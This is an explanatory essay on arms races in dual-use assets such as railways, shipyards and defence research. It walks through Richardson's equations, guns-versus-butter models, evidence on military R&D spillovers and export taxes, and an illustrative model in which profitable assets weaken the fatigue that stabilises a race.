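# Arms races in assets that also raise civilian output

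## What do the classic models of arms races assume about arms?

An arms race is a build-up in which each of two or more rivals adds military capability partly because the others do. Some of the assets they add also have civilian uses. A missile and a railway to the frontier may both alarm a neighbour, but the missile produces nothing and costs money to guard and maintain for as long as it exists. The railway can carry an army in a crisis and carries coal, grain and paying passengers in all the other years, so it may earn back its price and more.

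A railway of this kind is a dual-use asset, meaning equipment, infrastructure, technology or skill that serves both military and civilian purposes. Shipyards and AI systems are others. The standard theory of arms races fits the missile much better than the railway. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, singles out two approaches as particularly influential. In one, the rivals play a game and choose whether to arm. In the other, which Lewis Fry Richardson devised, each side's arms grow in reaction to the other's. (The word "race" is a little misleading for both: a race on a track has a finish line.)

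### Richardson's equations

Richardson (1881–1953) was a British physicist and meteorologist, and a Quaker. Watson (2026), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, traces the work on war back to Richardson's service with an ambulance unit in the First World War. The arms race model reached a wide readership only in 1960, after Richardson's death. It consists of two linked equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

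Here x and y are the arms of countries A and B, and dx/dt is the rate at which A's stock grows, for example in units per year. The reaction coefficient, k, measures how strongly A adds arms in response to each unit B holds. The fatigue coefficient, a, measures how strongly A's own stock slows further arming through cost and wear. The constant g, for grievance, covers any arming A would do even if B had no arms, which *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race* (Šiljak, 1976) attributes to a country's grievances and ambitions. Richardson also let g be negative, for a contented country. In the second equation, l, b and h are the equivalents of k, a and g for B.

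Suppose the two countries are alike, with a = 0.3, k = 0.2 and g = 1, and both start with no arms. At first only grievance has any effect, and each side adds 1 unit a year. When each holds 5 units, reaction adds 0.2 × 5 = 1, fatigue subtracts 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and grievance adds 1, so growth has slowed to 0.5 a year. At 10 units, reaction adds 2, fatigue subtracts 3 and grievance adds 1, so growth stops. Each side approaches that level slowly, holding about 6.3 units after ten years and 8.6 after twenty. Whenever a is larger than k, two identical countries each settle at g/(a − k). Doubling the grievance therefore doubles the final level, to 20 here, but does not start a runaway race.

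To see why the race settles, follow a single increase around the loop. B adds one unit and keeps it. A responds until the extra fatigue matches the extra reaction, which happens once A has added k/a units, here two-thirds. B responds to those in turn, adding l/b for each, again two-thirds. So the original unit comes back to B as four-ninths of a unit, the next lap brings back about a fifth, and the disturbance dies out. In general one unit comes back as kl/ab units. It comes back smaller than it left if

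ab > kl

that is, if the product of the fatigue coefficients exceeds the product of the reaction coefficients. This is the stability condition.

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reach the same condition formally. Let X and Y be the distances of the two stocks from their resting points. The grievances drop out, which leaves dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Eliminating Y gives an equation whose solutions grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ solves

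λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

Both roots are real, and they sum to −(a + b), which is negative. If ab > kl, their product is positive, so both roots are negative and every disturbance fades. If ab < kl, one root is positive, and almost any disturbance grows. In the worked example, the roots are −0.1 and −0.5.

If k rises to 0.4 and the other numbers stay the same, each side holds about 17 units after ten years and 64 after twenty, and the growth never stops. The equations still have a resting point, but it lies at −10, which seems meaningless for a quantity of arms. Richardson gave negative values a meaning by redefining x as a country's defence budget minus its exports to the rival, so that trade counted as cooperation and offset the arms. Depending on which side of the tipping point it starts, an unstable pair can then either move through disarmament into ever closer cooperation or enter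 a race "presumably followed by war", as Rapoport puts it in the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*.

War was Richardson's own interpretation of the runaway case, and it is an addition to the mathematics. No decision to use force appears anywhere in the equations. Smith notes that growth without limit could in principle end in bankruptcy instead. Whether it had to end in war was a question Richardson still put in 1951, in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*

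Richardson's evidence came from the years before 1914. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, and the yearly increase grew from £5.6 million to £50.3 million. The four yearly increases, plotted against the total, lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73. In a symmetric model that slope estimates k − a, and a positive value means an unstable race. The line reaches zero growth at about £195 million, just below the four powers' 1909 total.

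The fit is striking but is weak evidence for the model. Rapoport was unimpressed because the model had so many adjustable parameters and so few data points to match. Smith adds that military budgets would grow in the same way if each country responded to pressures at home, such as its own arms industry, and not to its rival. Later statistical work has found limited evidence of stable equations of this type. Such equations appeared to fit India and Pakistan well for 1962–97, but the pattern then seems to have broken down, at about the time both countries went nuclear.

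The main criticism is that the equations describe reactions without explaining choices. Richardson conceded as much, calling them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The governments in the model have no aims. They don't weigh another battleship against schools or lower taxes, or consider how the rival will respond to it. So when circumstances change, the model offers no way to work out the new values of k and a. Rapoport partly defends the model by arguing that theories of rational strategy take each state's interests as given, and so explain little about why two states became enemies in the first place. That seems fair, but a theory of what governments do when arms become cheaper, or start to raise civilian output, has to include how governments choose.

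### Guns versus butter

In a guns-versus-butter model, each state divides its resources between arms ("guns") and consumable output ("butter"), and which state gets contested output depends on their arms. In *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of this literature, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) credit the economist Trygve Haavelmo with first modeling the underlying choice between producing things and taking them, in 1954.

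Any such model needs a contest function, the rule that turns both sides' arms into each side's share of what is contested. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, mostly use the simplest one, own arms divided by total arms:

share of state 1 = G₁/(G₁ + G₂)

A state with three units of arms against a rival's one gets 75 per cent. If neither side has any arms, the fraction is undefined, so Garfinkel and Skaperdas give each side half. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer says the share can be either the probability of winning everything or the proportion of the prize each side ends up with. Under the second reading, two governments that both know who would win a fight over a disputed territory or market can divide it peacefully, and their arms still shape the bargain.

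For the baseline, give each state one unit of resources and let everything either of them produces be open to capture. State 1 puts G₁ into arms and makes 1 − G₁ of butter, and state 2 does likewise. Total output is 2 − G₁ − G₂, and state 1 consumes

G₁/(G₁ + G₂) × (2 − G₁ − G₂)

Suppose the rival puts half its resources into arms. State 1's options then look like this:

| Own arms | Own share | Total output | Own consumption |
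|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The best reply to 0.5 is 0.5. Since the states are identical, the same holds for the rival, and neither has a reason to move. Calculus confirms it. A little more arms raises state 1's share at the rate G₂/(G₁ + G₂)², which multiplies total output, and it costs state 1 its own share of the butter forgone. Setting the gain equal to the cost, with both sides holding the same G, gives

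(1 − G)/(2G) = 1/2

and so G = 0.5. Each state puts half its resources into arms and consumes 0.5. Had neither armed, each would have consumed 1.

Both states would be better off if neither armed, but mutual disarmament cannot last in this game. A state that spends a hundredth of its resources on arms against an unarmed rival takes the whole output of both countries, 1.99 units. Partial restraint is also unstable. If both held their arms at 0.1, each would consume 0.9, but a state that secretly raised its arms to about 0.35 would consume 1.21 and leave its neighbour with 0.35. The game has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had defected. Here, though, the players choose how much to arm, so they can defect by different amounts.

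The waste is so large partly because a state loses only some of the butter it gives up to arm. When it gives up a unit in equilibrium, it loses only half a unit, because its rival would have captured the other half.

The figure of one half depends on the contest function. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version that raises each side's arms to a power m, where a higher m makes an advantage in arms count for more. In the symmetric game, each side spends m/(1 + m) of its resources on arms. This share is one half in the baseline, where m = 1, and falls to a third when m = 0.5, leaving each side two-thirds to consume. The figure also depends on the assumption that all output is open to capture, which is extreme because most states keep most of what they produce in most years. The baseline is best read as a worst case against which to measure changes.

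### Where each model puts the cost

Both models assume that arms are costly and contribute nothing to the civilian economy. Skaperdas and Vaidya make this assumption explicit. They define "pure conflict" as a contest in which the parties' costly efforts work against each other and bring no benefit to third parties, which rules out "any socially productive role" for those efforts. Their examples include arming, whether or not a war follows. They contrast pure conflict with employees competing for a promotion, who also work against each other but whose effort adds to the firm's output. Two states racing to build railways are in part like those employees, because the railways also add to civilian output.

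In Richardson's model, the fatigue coefficient represents the cost of arms. The term −ax is the only one in the first equation that restrains A when it has a grievance and an armed rival. If arms were no burden, a would be zero, so ab would be zero, and the stability condition would fail for any positive reaction coefficients, however small. Šiljak shows that, with any number of countries, the race can be stable only if every country feels the "expense and fatigue" of its arms.

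However, Smith points out that the same equation would result if a measured bureaucratic inertia or how fast a government closes the gap to some desired level of arms. In either case, an asset that paid for itself might not change a. The case for placing the cost in a rests on Richardson's own account of the coefficient, which is also the natural one for a model without a budget.

In the guns-versus-butter game, a side that puts G of its resources into arms has only 1 − G left to produce butter. This loss of butter reduces total output from 2 to 1 when both sides arm, and it also keeps each side from arming further.

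A model can include economic growth and still assume that arms spending only reduces a country's capital. Metz and Viorel (2020), in *Nonlinear economic growth dynamics in the context of a military arms race*, combine Richardson-type equations with a standard growth model, in which each country builds up capital by saving part of its output. Military spending only reduces that capital. In their example, one country has a 20 per cent lead in technology, and the race leaves it with 2.8 units of capital per worker against its rival's 1.3. With the military term set to zero, the same equations give 5.2 and 4.0. Both countries therefore lose much of their capital to the race, and the weaker one loses a larger share.

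## In what ways can an asset be both military and productive?

A trunk railway, a passenger liner, a computer or a defence laboratory can serve the military and also raise civilian output. Metz and Viorel's growth model treats arms spending as a pure loss of capital, so it overstates the loss from spending on these assets. All four are called "dual-use", but each changes the cost of arming in a different way.

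### Four meanings of "dual-use"

A trunk railway is a case of joint use, in which the country pays once for both a civilian and a military service. Suppose a government spends 100 on a line to the frontier that produces civilian benefits of 80, while a purely commercial line at the same price would have produced 100. The frontier line's civilian yield, θ, is 0.8, where θ is the civilian output a unit of arms also gives, as a share of what the same resources would give in purely civilian use. The country gives up only 20 in civilian benefits for the military advantage, and at a yield of 1 it would give up nothing. The yield drops when the two uses conflict, as when troop trains displace freight during a mobilisation.

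A passenger liner can carry tourists or troops, but not on the same voyage, and a navy has to convert it before using it. In peacetime it operates as a civilian ship, and the only added expense is for military features such as decks strong enough to take guns. The greater loss comes with conversion, when the country gives up all of the ship's civilian service. Factories involve the same trade-off. In the Second World War, the United States turned its entire car industry over to military production and banned the sale of new cars, as Ilzetzki (2025) recounts in *Guns and Growth*, a survey of the economics of military build-ups. The time needed for conversion can matter as much as the lost civilian output. A shipyard that needs two years to switch from tankers to destroyers can't supply any destroyers for a war that lasts six months, though a yard that already builds both, as some in China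 do, may switch much faster.

Computing raises productivity in both the military and civilian sectors, but each hour of a worker's time still goes to one or the other. Suppose each of a country's 100 workers can make one unit of either guns or butter, and better computers raise that to 1.2 units. With half the workers in each sector, output rises from 50 units of each good to 60, but making one more gun still means giving up one unit of butter. That trade-off changes in favor of guns only if the technology raises productivity more in the arms factories. If each worker could make 1.4 guns or 1.2 units of butter, one more gun would mean giving up about 0.86 units of butter. The same technology would also help a rival, which raises the question of whether to share it.

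A defence laboratory produces spillovers, meaning gains in civilian productivity from military spending or research (the term also covers gains in the other direction). The US Department of Defense paid for ARPANET, the computer network that preceded the internet, and civilians got most of the benefit years later. With spillovers, a state pays the full price of arming up front and recovers an uncertain part of it later. Rivals may also benefit. In a study of microchips that Ilzetzki summarises, Irwin and Klenow found that each 1 per cent of extra production experience cut a firm's costs by 0.2 per cent and other firms' costs by about a third as much, and that foreign firms gained as much as domestic ones. A government that buys chips for its missiles may therefore lower costs for the other side's chipmakers.

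### How large is the civilian gain?

The civilian value of a particular railway or shipyard depends on where it is and who uses it. Spillovers are easier to estimate in general, and most of the statistical work is about them.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of public research money is that governments may favour industries that were about to grow anyway, which would make the money look more productive than it was. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) address this by using defence budgets, because a country's total spending on defence research changes largely for military and political reasons. They follow industries in OECD countries and individual firms in France over time. They predict how much each industry's funding would change when the total changes, and use only that predicted change to estimate the effect. They find that a 10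 per cent increase in government research funding led companies to spend roughly 5 per cent more of their own money on research, so public funding attracted private research rather than displacing it.

Governments also stimulate research by buying things. *Both Guns and Butter?* (Atkinson 2014) cites Mirko Draca's study of American companies between 1966 and 2003, which found that a 10 per cent increase in military procurement was associated with a 0.7 per cent increase in both company-funded research and patents. That was twice the effect of an equivalent increase in civilian sales. Atkinson takes this as a reason to protect defence budgets. But research and patents are only inputs to civilian productivity, and a patent on a missile guidance system may never contribute to it.

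The most famous successes come from the Second World War. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat describe how the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American agency that led much of the wartime research, developed technologies and medical treatments that helped to win the war and also transformed civilian life. Defence research can include medicine, and a drug that saves a wounded soldier will usually save a civilian as well.

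Using archival data on American wartime aircraft plants, Ilzetzki finds that a 1 per cent increase in demand raised a plant's productivity by 0.4 per cent within a year, and by more if the plant was already near capacity. Managers who could not meet their orders with existing methods adopted production lines and interchangeable parts, and by the end of the war they were subcontracting more than 30 per cent of the work. This is good evidence that military demand makes arms cheaper, but weaker evidence of a civilian gain, because most of the new methods came from the civilian car industry.

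Ilzetzki combines the research and learning effects and suggests that a temporary military build-up of 1 per cent of GDP could raise long-run productivity by a quarter of a per cent. If the build-up lasted one year and the gain were permanent, the extra output would equal the outlay after four years. If the same gain took five years of extra spending, it would take twenty years. An extra billion of military spending probably buys more civilian technology in the United States than in the EU, because the United States puts 16 per cent of its military budget into research and development and the EU puts in 4.5 per cent.

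None of these estimates measures civilian yield, which compares an asset with what the same resources would have produced in civilian use. Most of the studies compare defence spending with less spending. A defence laboratory could have large spillovers and still be a poor way to get civilian technology, if a civilian laboratory with the same budget would have produced more. Ilzetzki accepts that funding research on merit alone would be more efficient. The counter-argument is that legislatures fund research more readily when it serves a mission. The American government spends about ten times as much on research with a set mission, mostly defence, as on open-ended research. The net gain from defence research may be small or negative if the money would otherwise have gone to civilian science, but the spillover adds to growth if the money would have gone to tax cuts and consumption.

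### Does military spending crowd out civilian investment?

Producing arms can also reduce civilian output by taking engineers, steel and savings that civilian firms would have used. Economists measure the short-run effect with a multiplier, the change in GDP for each extra dollar of government spending. If the multiplier is 1, GDP grows by the value of the new arms and the rest of the economy's output is unchanged. If it is below 1, private spending falls.

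Estimates in Ilzetzki's survey of how much output rises per dollar of military spending run from about 0.6 to 1.5. Ramey and Zubairy, using American data that include both world wars, find about two-thirds, so private consumption and investment fall by a dollar for every three dollars the military spends. Nakamura and Steinsson find 1.5 by comparing American states that received more military orders with states that received fewer. Much of the gap arises because a comparison between states leaves out effects shared by all of them, such as higher interest rates or federal taxes, which are the main ways a national build-up would crowd out private spending. The lower figures therefore seem the better guide for a country deciding whether to join an arms race, unless its central bank keeps interest rates down and the government borrows most of the money.

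Even with a multiplier of two-thirds, a dollar of arms spending reduces private spending by only 33 cents, compared with a full dollar in the guns-versus-butter model. But the multiplier is a short-run figure. Part of the expansion comes from putting idle workers and machines to use, which a state can do only once, so extra output could not keep offsetting two-thirds of its arms spending through decades of rivalry.

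Long-run comparisons between countries have settled very little about how military spending affects growth. Ram reviewed the early work in 1995 and found little correlation, positive or negative, between the two. Two later analyses pooled many studies; one found a positive relationship and the other found none. In 2020, Dunne and Smith found no link between military spending and either growth or investment. These results do not show that arms are harmless, because countries that grow quickly can afford more weapons, which could hide a real cost. The cost could also be exaggerated, since countries under threat may both arm and grow slowly.

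In *Guns and Butter*, Marzian and Trebesch identify 114 booms in military spending across 20 countries between 1870 and 2022, and find little evidence that governments paid for them by cutting social spending. Governments financed wartime booms mainly with debt, and peacetime booms with a more even mix of debt and taxes. Taxpayers therefore still give up some of their own consumption, either at once or when the debt falls due.

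### A growth model with both effects

Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, puts the innovation gain and the crowding-out loss into one equation. Output is proportional to the stock of capital. The country invests a fifth of whatever is left after military spending, and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. If M is the military burden, meaning military spending as a share of GDP, then

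growth = 0.2 × (1 − M) × 0.3 × (1 + 5M − 60M²) − 0.05

The term (1 − M) is the crowding out, since output that goes to the military is not available for investment. The last bracket is the effect on productivity. The 5M stands for useful defence research and for learning in high-tech industries. The −60M² stands for the harm from secrecy, misallocated talent and over-specialisation, which is negligible at first and grows quickly. Evaluating the equation with and without that bracket separates the two effects:

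| Military burden (% of GDP) | Growth with crowding out only (%) | Growth with both effects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.33 |
| 3.2 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.27 |
| 6.5 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Growth peaks at a military burden of about 3.2 per cent, where defence research and learning have made capital about 10 per cent more productive. Above about 6.5 per cent, the country grows more slowly than it would with no military.

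The rise and fall depends heavily on the 5 and the 60, which Chakraborty chose to give a plausible curve and did not estimate from evidence. Starting from zero, military spending raises growth only if the first coefficient is larger than 1, meaning that a burden of 1 per cent of GDP makes all the country's capital more than 1 per cent more productive. With a smaller coefficient, the curve slopes down from the start, as in the middle column. The equation also treats all military spending alike, so a research laboratory and a barracks of the same cost have the same effect on growth.

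### Which goods matter to a rival's army?

Dual use is also a trade problem for governments, because a good sold to a foreign factory may end up with a foreign army. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, note that neodymium magnets costing about two dollars go into both the radar of the F-35 fighter and the adjustable seats of a Tesla, and that computer-controlled machine tools make parts for both Iskander missiles and golf clubs.

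In this usage "dual-use" describes a type of good. Each magnet goes into either a radar or a car seat, so having two markets does not by itself offset any of the cost of arming, though a larger market may make magnets cheaper for everyone. The category is also very wide. The EU's customs list of dual-use goods grew from about 600 product codes in 2007 to about 1,200 in 2023, and the share of world trade it covered rose from 25 to 45 per cent. Most of that trade is civilian, and Alekseev and Lin note that "not every chip can be put into a missile".

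To find out which goods matter most, they give each one a score for military use between zero and one. The score has two parts:

military use = military centrality / e

Military centrality is the share of a good's sales that ends up with the military, directly or inside other products. If a steelmaker sells nothing to the armed forces but half its steel goes into tanks, that half counts. Alekseev and Lin calculate it for the United States from defence contracts and 2018 data on what each industry buys from the others. The divisor, e, is 1 or more and measures how readily buyers switch between supplying countries. A good with a centrality of 0.6 scores 0.4 if e is 1.5 but 0.1 if e is 6, because withholding it would do little harm to an army that could buy it elsewhere.

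Aluminium powders score highest, at 0.66 and 0.64, followed by warships at 0.58 and tanks at 0.56. Cruise ships, tankers and cargo vessels all score about 0.40, although navies have little use for cruise ships, probably because the data describe industries. American shipyards sell much of their output to the navy, and that share counts towards the score of every kind of ship. The score is therefore a fair guide to how important a shipyard is to the military, but not to how important a single ship is.

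Alekseev and Lin check the score against the EU's 2018 dual-use list. The chance of being listed rises from 5 per cent for the lowest-scoring goods to 50 per cent for the highest. A curve based on the score explains 85 per cent of the variation in listing rates, compared with 59 per cent for military centrality alone and 35 per cent for the share of direct sales to the military. So officials seem to take account of indirect sales and of how easily a buyer could find another supplier, whether or not they think in those terms. However, the 85 per cent must refer to average rates for groups of goods. The score is a much weaker guide to whether an individual good is listed, since about half of the highest-scoring goods are not.

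Semiconductors score lower than radio electronics, partly because buyers can substitute civilian versions and stockpile them easily. Alekseev and Lin add that some chips, such as Nvidia's AI chips, may still be a chokepoint for innovation, which a score based on current sales cannot capture.

### When is it worth taxing exports?

An export tax on a dual-use good hurts the rival's army, but the taxing country bears part of the cost. Alekseev and Lin illustrate this with American chips sold to China. Roughly 20 cents' worth of each dollar of sales ends up with the Chinese military, and roughly 10 cents' worth returns to the United States inside imported electronics. A tax therefore raises the price of chips for the Chinese army and of electronics for American households.

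The best tax rate, t, balances the two. Leaving aside the ordinary motive of getting a better price from foreigners, and any Chinese tariff, their formula comes to

t/(1 + t) = (0.20w − 0.10)/e

where w is the weight the United States gives to the military contest relative to consumption, and e again measures how easily the buyer can switch. Take e = 2. If w is 0.5, the two effects cancel and the best tax is zero. If w is 1, it is about 5 per cent, and if tension raises w to 3, it is 33 per cent. If China could then replace American chips much more easily, so that e rose to 10, the best tax would fall back to about 5 per cent. A government that can only ban a good or leave it alone should ban it once the best tax would be high enough.

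Such a rule needs a value for w, and so for winning. Alekseev and Lin infer one from what the United States already spends. They assume that the government arms until the last dollar of military spending is worth as much as a dollar left with households. Arms work through a contest function like the one in the guns-versus-butter game, with an exponent of about 0.5, which they estimate from how American spending responded to that of the Eastern bloc. With fixed wages and prices, the condition gives

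prize = S / (0.5 × p × (1 − p))

where S is the value of American military strength and p is the American share of the contest. For evenly matched rivals p is 0.5, and the prize is simply eight times S. Everything then depends on what counts as military strength. Each row below adds something to the row above, and all figures are percentages of American GDP in 2018:

| What counts as strength | Its value | Prize, wages and prices fixed | Prize, wages and prices adjusting |
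|---|---|---|---|
| Annual military budget | 3.3 | 27 | 36 |
| + existing American stockpile | 16.4 | 132 | 179 |
| + allies' budgets | 18.0 | 145 | 197 |
| + allies' stockpiles | 22.7 | 183 | 249 |

The main estimate, the bottom right-hand figure, is that the United States values winning a conflict with China at 2.5 times annual US GDP. Alekseev and Lin chose the top of the range because security has worsened and military spending has risen since 2018, and because nobody knows the size of secret budgets. Counting only the annual budget would cut the estimate to about a seventh of that. The equivalent figure for China is about 1.4 times US GDP.

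Two further assumptions probably raise the estimate. The calculation assumes that the whole American military budget is aimed at China, although some of it serves other purposes, and that the government spends the right amount. If Congress buys some weapons to protect jobs at home, the formula also counts that spending as a desire to win. It is safer to conclude that the United States acts as if the stakes were large, between a third of a year's output and two and a half years' worth.

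Withholding goods achieves little in the model. The best American export taxes would improve the ratio of American to Chinese military strength by 1.7 per cent, and China's best taxes would improve its own position by 2.1 per cent. If America's allies joined in, the American effect would be three times as large as China's, but smuggling through third countries would cut either effect by more than half. Shifting resources at home from export industries into defence production would move the ratio by 11 per cent. A state that wants a military advantage therefore gains much more from producing military goods than from restricting exports, even though military goods in this model give households only security.

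## What happens to Richardson's equations when arms pay for themselves?

In Richardson's equations a country's own arms slow its arming through the fatigue coefficient, a, which Richardson understood mainly as a cost. An asset that earns money covers part of its own cost, so it ought to lower a. Let ρ be the part of the asset's yearly civilian return that its owner puts back into more of the same asset. If a railway earns 10 per cent a year on what it cost, and the government spends half of that on new track, ρ is 0.05. The first equation becomes

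dx/dt = ky − (a − ρ)x + g

and the second changes in the same way. This is a simple illustration and not a published model, and the coefficients in the examples are invented.

ρ can be low even when the civilian yield, θ, is high. If purely civilian investments earn 10 per cent, a railway with a θ of 0.8 earns 8 per cent, but ρ is zero if the treasury spends all the profit on schools. ρ also leaves out spillovers to the rest of the economy, which Chu and Lai (2009) model for defence research in *On the Growth and Welfare Effects of Defense R&D*. Spillovers make a country richer, but it need not spend the extra income on arms.

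### When does the race stop settling?

In the original example, two identical countries with a = 0.3, k = 0.2 and g = 1 settled at 10 units each. The resting level is now g/(a − ρ − k), so a ρ of 0.05 doubles it to 20. This small return has a large effect because it halves the gap between fatigue and reaction, which was only 0.1 to begin with.

At ρ = 0.1 the gap closes and there is no resting level. At ρ = 0.12 each stock grows every year by 2 per cent plus the 1 unit from grievance. As the stock grows, that unit becomes a smaller share of it, so the growth rate falls towards 2 per cent a year.

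Now suppose that only a share m of the rival's stock looks threatening. A government may ignore a rival's new railway line to a coalfield and react only to one that ends at its frontier. Reaction then falls from k to mk. If half the stock looks threatening and ρ is still 0.12, fatigue is 0.18 and reaction is 0.1, so the race settles again, at 1/(0.18 − 0.1) = 12.5 units.

| ρ | m | Stock after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Resting level |
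|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 7.9 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 20 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 11.1 | 24.6 | 85.9 | none |
| 0.12 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

For two identical countries, the race settles if

ρ + mk < a

Dual use can therefore destabilise a race or calm it. A missile has a ρ of zero and an m of 1. A suburban railway may have a high ρ, but its m is close to zero, so neighbours can build many of them without alarming each other. The most destabilising assets are both profitable and alarming, such as a busy trunk line to a disputed border.

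How much of a stock looks threatening depends partly on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and partly on politics. Suppose the race in the last row has come to rest at 12.5 units, and a war scare or a leaked mobilisation plan then persuades each side that all of the other's railways are military. This raises m to 1, even though neither side has laid new track. Each side starts building again at 1.25 units a year, and the race no longer has a resting level. *A mathematical model of arm races* (2025) makes a related distinction between each rival's true military strength and its estimated strength.

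### What if the reaction takes years?

The condition above assumes that governments respond at once, which nobody can do with a railway or a dockyard. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, work out how long a delay the equations can tolerate. For identical countries their formula simplifies to

longest delay = π / (2 × (fatigue + reaction))

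In the original example, the limit on the delay is π/(2 × 0.5), or about 3.1 years. With a longer delay, each side keeps responding to a lead that has already disappeared, so both sides overshoot in turn. The lead passes back and forth in ever larger swings, with each full cycle taking about twelve and a half years at first. Faria and Martynyuk show that an earlier analysis by Hill was mistaken in putting the limit three times as high.

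Dual use again has opposing effects. With ρ = 0.12 and m = 0.5, fatigue and reaction are both weaker, so there is less overshooting and the limit rises to 5.6 years. But a trunk line or a shipyard may take longer to plan and build than a stock of rifles. The formula is probably too strict, because it delays a government's response to its own spending as much as its response to the rival's, but a finance ministry notices its own deficit fairly quickly.

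Faria and Martynyuk also cap hostility, the grievance term, on the grounds that hatred eventually saturates. That cap would not stop a race in assets with a high enough return, because reinvested profits would drive the growth. Their results also require fatigue to stay positive, and a profitable asset can push it to zero or below.

### Growth without a rival

If ρ is greater than a, the stock grows without limit even when k is zero. With a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.35, a country with no rival would expand its railways at a rate tending to 5 per cent a year. If two neighbours had such railways, both networks would grow exponentially, and their growth curves might look just like those of an arms race.

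But when ρ is between 0.1 and 0.3, the race grows without limit only because of the rivalry. At ρ = 0.12, a country without a rival would stop at 1/0.18, or about 5.6 units. Rapid growth in a profitable asset may therefore be entirely due to rivalry or unrelated to it.

Smith points out a third possibility, that both countries are responding to some other country. Richardson's test cannot distinguish these cases. For a profitable asset, the slope that represented k − a in the pre-1914 data would be k − a + ρ, so a strong reaction and a good return would raise it in the same way. This is a minor problem for the defence budgets Richardson used, since most of that money bought things with no commercial return, but it would be a serious one for a plot of railway mileage.

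Better evidence would be government behavior that profit cannot explain, such as speeding up construction soon after a rival announces a new line, or paying for track that no private investor would fund. It would also help to compare the rivals with similar countries that had no enemy on their border.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

No railway network grows at 2 per cent a year for ever, because investors build the best routes first and later lines earn less. Suppose ρ starts at 0.12 and falls by 0.0008 with every unit built. At 50 units, ρ is 0.08, so fatigue is 0.22. Reaction then adds 10 units a year, fatigue subtracts 11 and grievance adds 1, so the race again has a limit, at five times the level for pure weapons.

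That limit would be hard to foresee. After twenty years each side has 21.8 units, compared with 24.6 if the return never fell. The difference is obvious only after fifty years, when each side has 43 units instead of 86. A government would have to guess from the first two decades whether it is in a runaway race.

In many models of this kind, whether growth has a limit depends on the modeler's assumptions. Chakraborty assumes that each extra unit of capital produces as much as the last, so military spending can permanently change a country's growth rate. Chakraborty notes that in a standard model with diminishing returns, military spending would mainly change the level of income.

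Some military assets have increasing returns to scale. Missile-guidance software, for example, may cost a fortune to develop but almost nothing to copy. In *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, Brito and Intriligator (1999) argue that information, electronics and software have made increasing returns so common in weapons production that economists should abandon Richardson's model, which assumes constant or diminishing returns. Their main result is that, with increasing returns, an arms race can settle at any of several stable levels.

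A small change to the original example shows how. The values k = 0.2 and g = 1 stay the same, but fatigue is 0.3 while a country has fewer than 20 units and 0.22 once it has more, because large factories and shared software have made each unit cheaper to keep. Two countries that start with 19 units each will drift down to 10, while two that start with 21 each will climb to 50.

Having two resting levels changes what arms control can do. In Richardson's stable case there is only one, so if two countries cut their stocks and then react to each other as before, the stocks return to where they were. With two resting levels, a single agreement that brought both sides from 50 units to below 20 would hold by itself, since neither would then have a reason to rebuild. Brito and Intriligator conclude that both sides are better off at the lower level, but they are writing about weapons. If the units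 are computers or shipyards that also serve civilians, both countries may be richer at the higher level, and their governments may not want to leave it.

Increasing returns also help whoever is ahead. Smith infers that weaker parties will look for other technologies, including terrorist attacks, that don't give the leader this advantage. Brito and Intriligator add that rivals might specialise and trade weapons with each other, or that a third country might supply both.

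The price of hardware was the main restraint on each side in the Anglo-German naval race and the Soviet-American missile race. A related argument is that this price restrains countries less if military strength depends more on skilled people and what they know. A design does not wear out with use, and engineers who have built one system can usually build the next one faster. Richardson's a is then low, which makes a stable resting level less likely. This argument seems right but incomplete, because skilled people are scarce too, and competition for them pushes up their pay.

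### Governments that look ahead

Richardson's equations leave out how governments decide what to spend on weapons. *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 1987) derives them from a game in which two governments, "the West" and "the East", each choose their spending over time. Spending reduces consumption and leisure, while security depends on the difference between the two sides' weapons stocks. Each side wants to be ahead by a certain amount, but they cannot both be ahead at once.

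In one version each government can see the other's stock and adjusts to it. Its best policy then has exactly Richardson's form, and the coefficients acquire definite meanings. Grievance comes from the lead it would like to have. Reaction depends on how quickly an extra unit of lead loses its value. Fatigue is the sum of the reaction coefficient and the rate at which weapons wear out:

a = k + wear

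The running example fits if weapons wear out at 10 per cent a year, since 0.3 = 0.2 + 0.1. The gap between a and k, which decides whether the race settles, is then the rate of wear. If a productive asset lowers fatigue by ρ, the race no longer has a resting level once the asset earns more than it needs to replace itself. For a railway that wears out at 3 per cent a year, reinvested profits of 4 per cent would be enough. This is only a rough guide, because a government choosing its best policy would also revise k and g once its arms earned a return.

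In the other version, neither government can see the rival's stock, so each commits to a spending plan at the start, and both end up with more weapons. Suppose governments discount the future at 5 per cent a year and the cost of spending starts from zero and rises steadily. With the coefficients of the running example, each side would then like a lead of about two units. Each holds 10 units when stocks are visible and 23.3 when they are hidden, and neither side gets the lead in either case.

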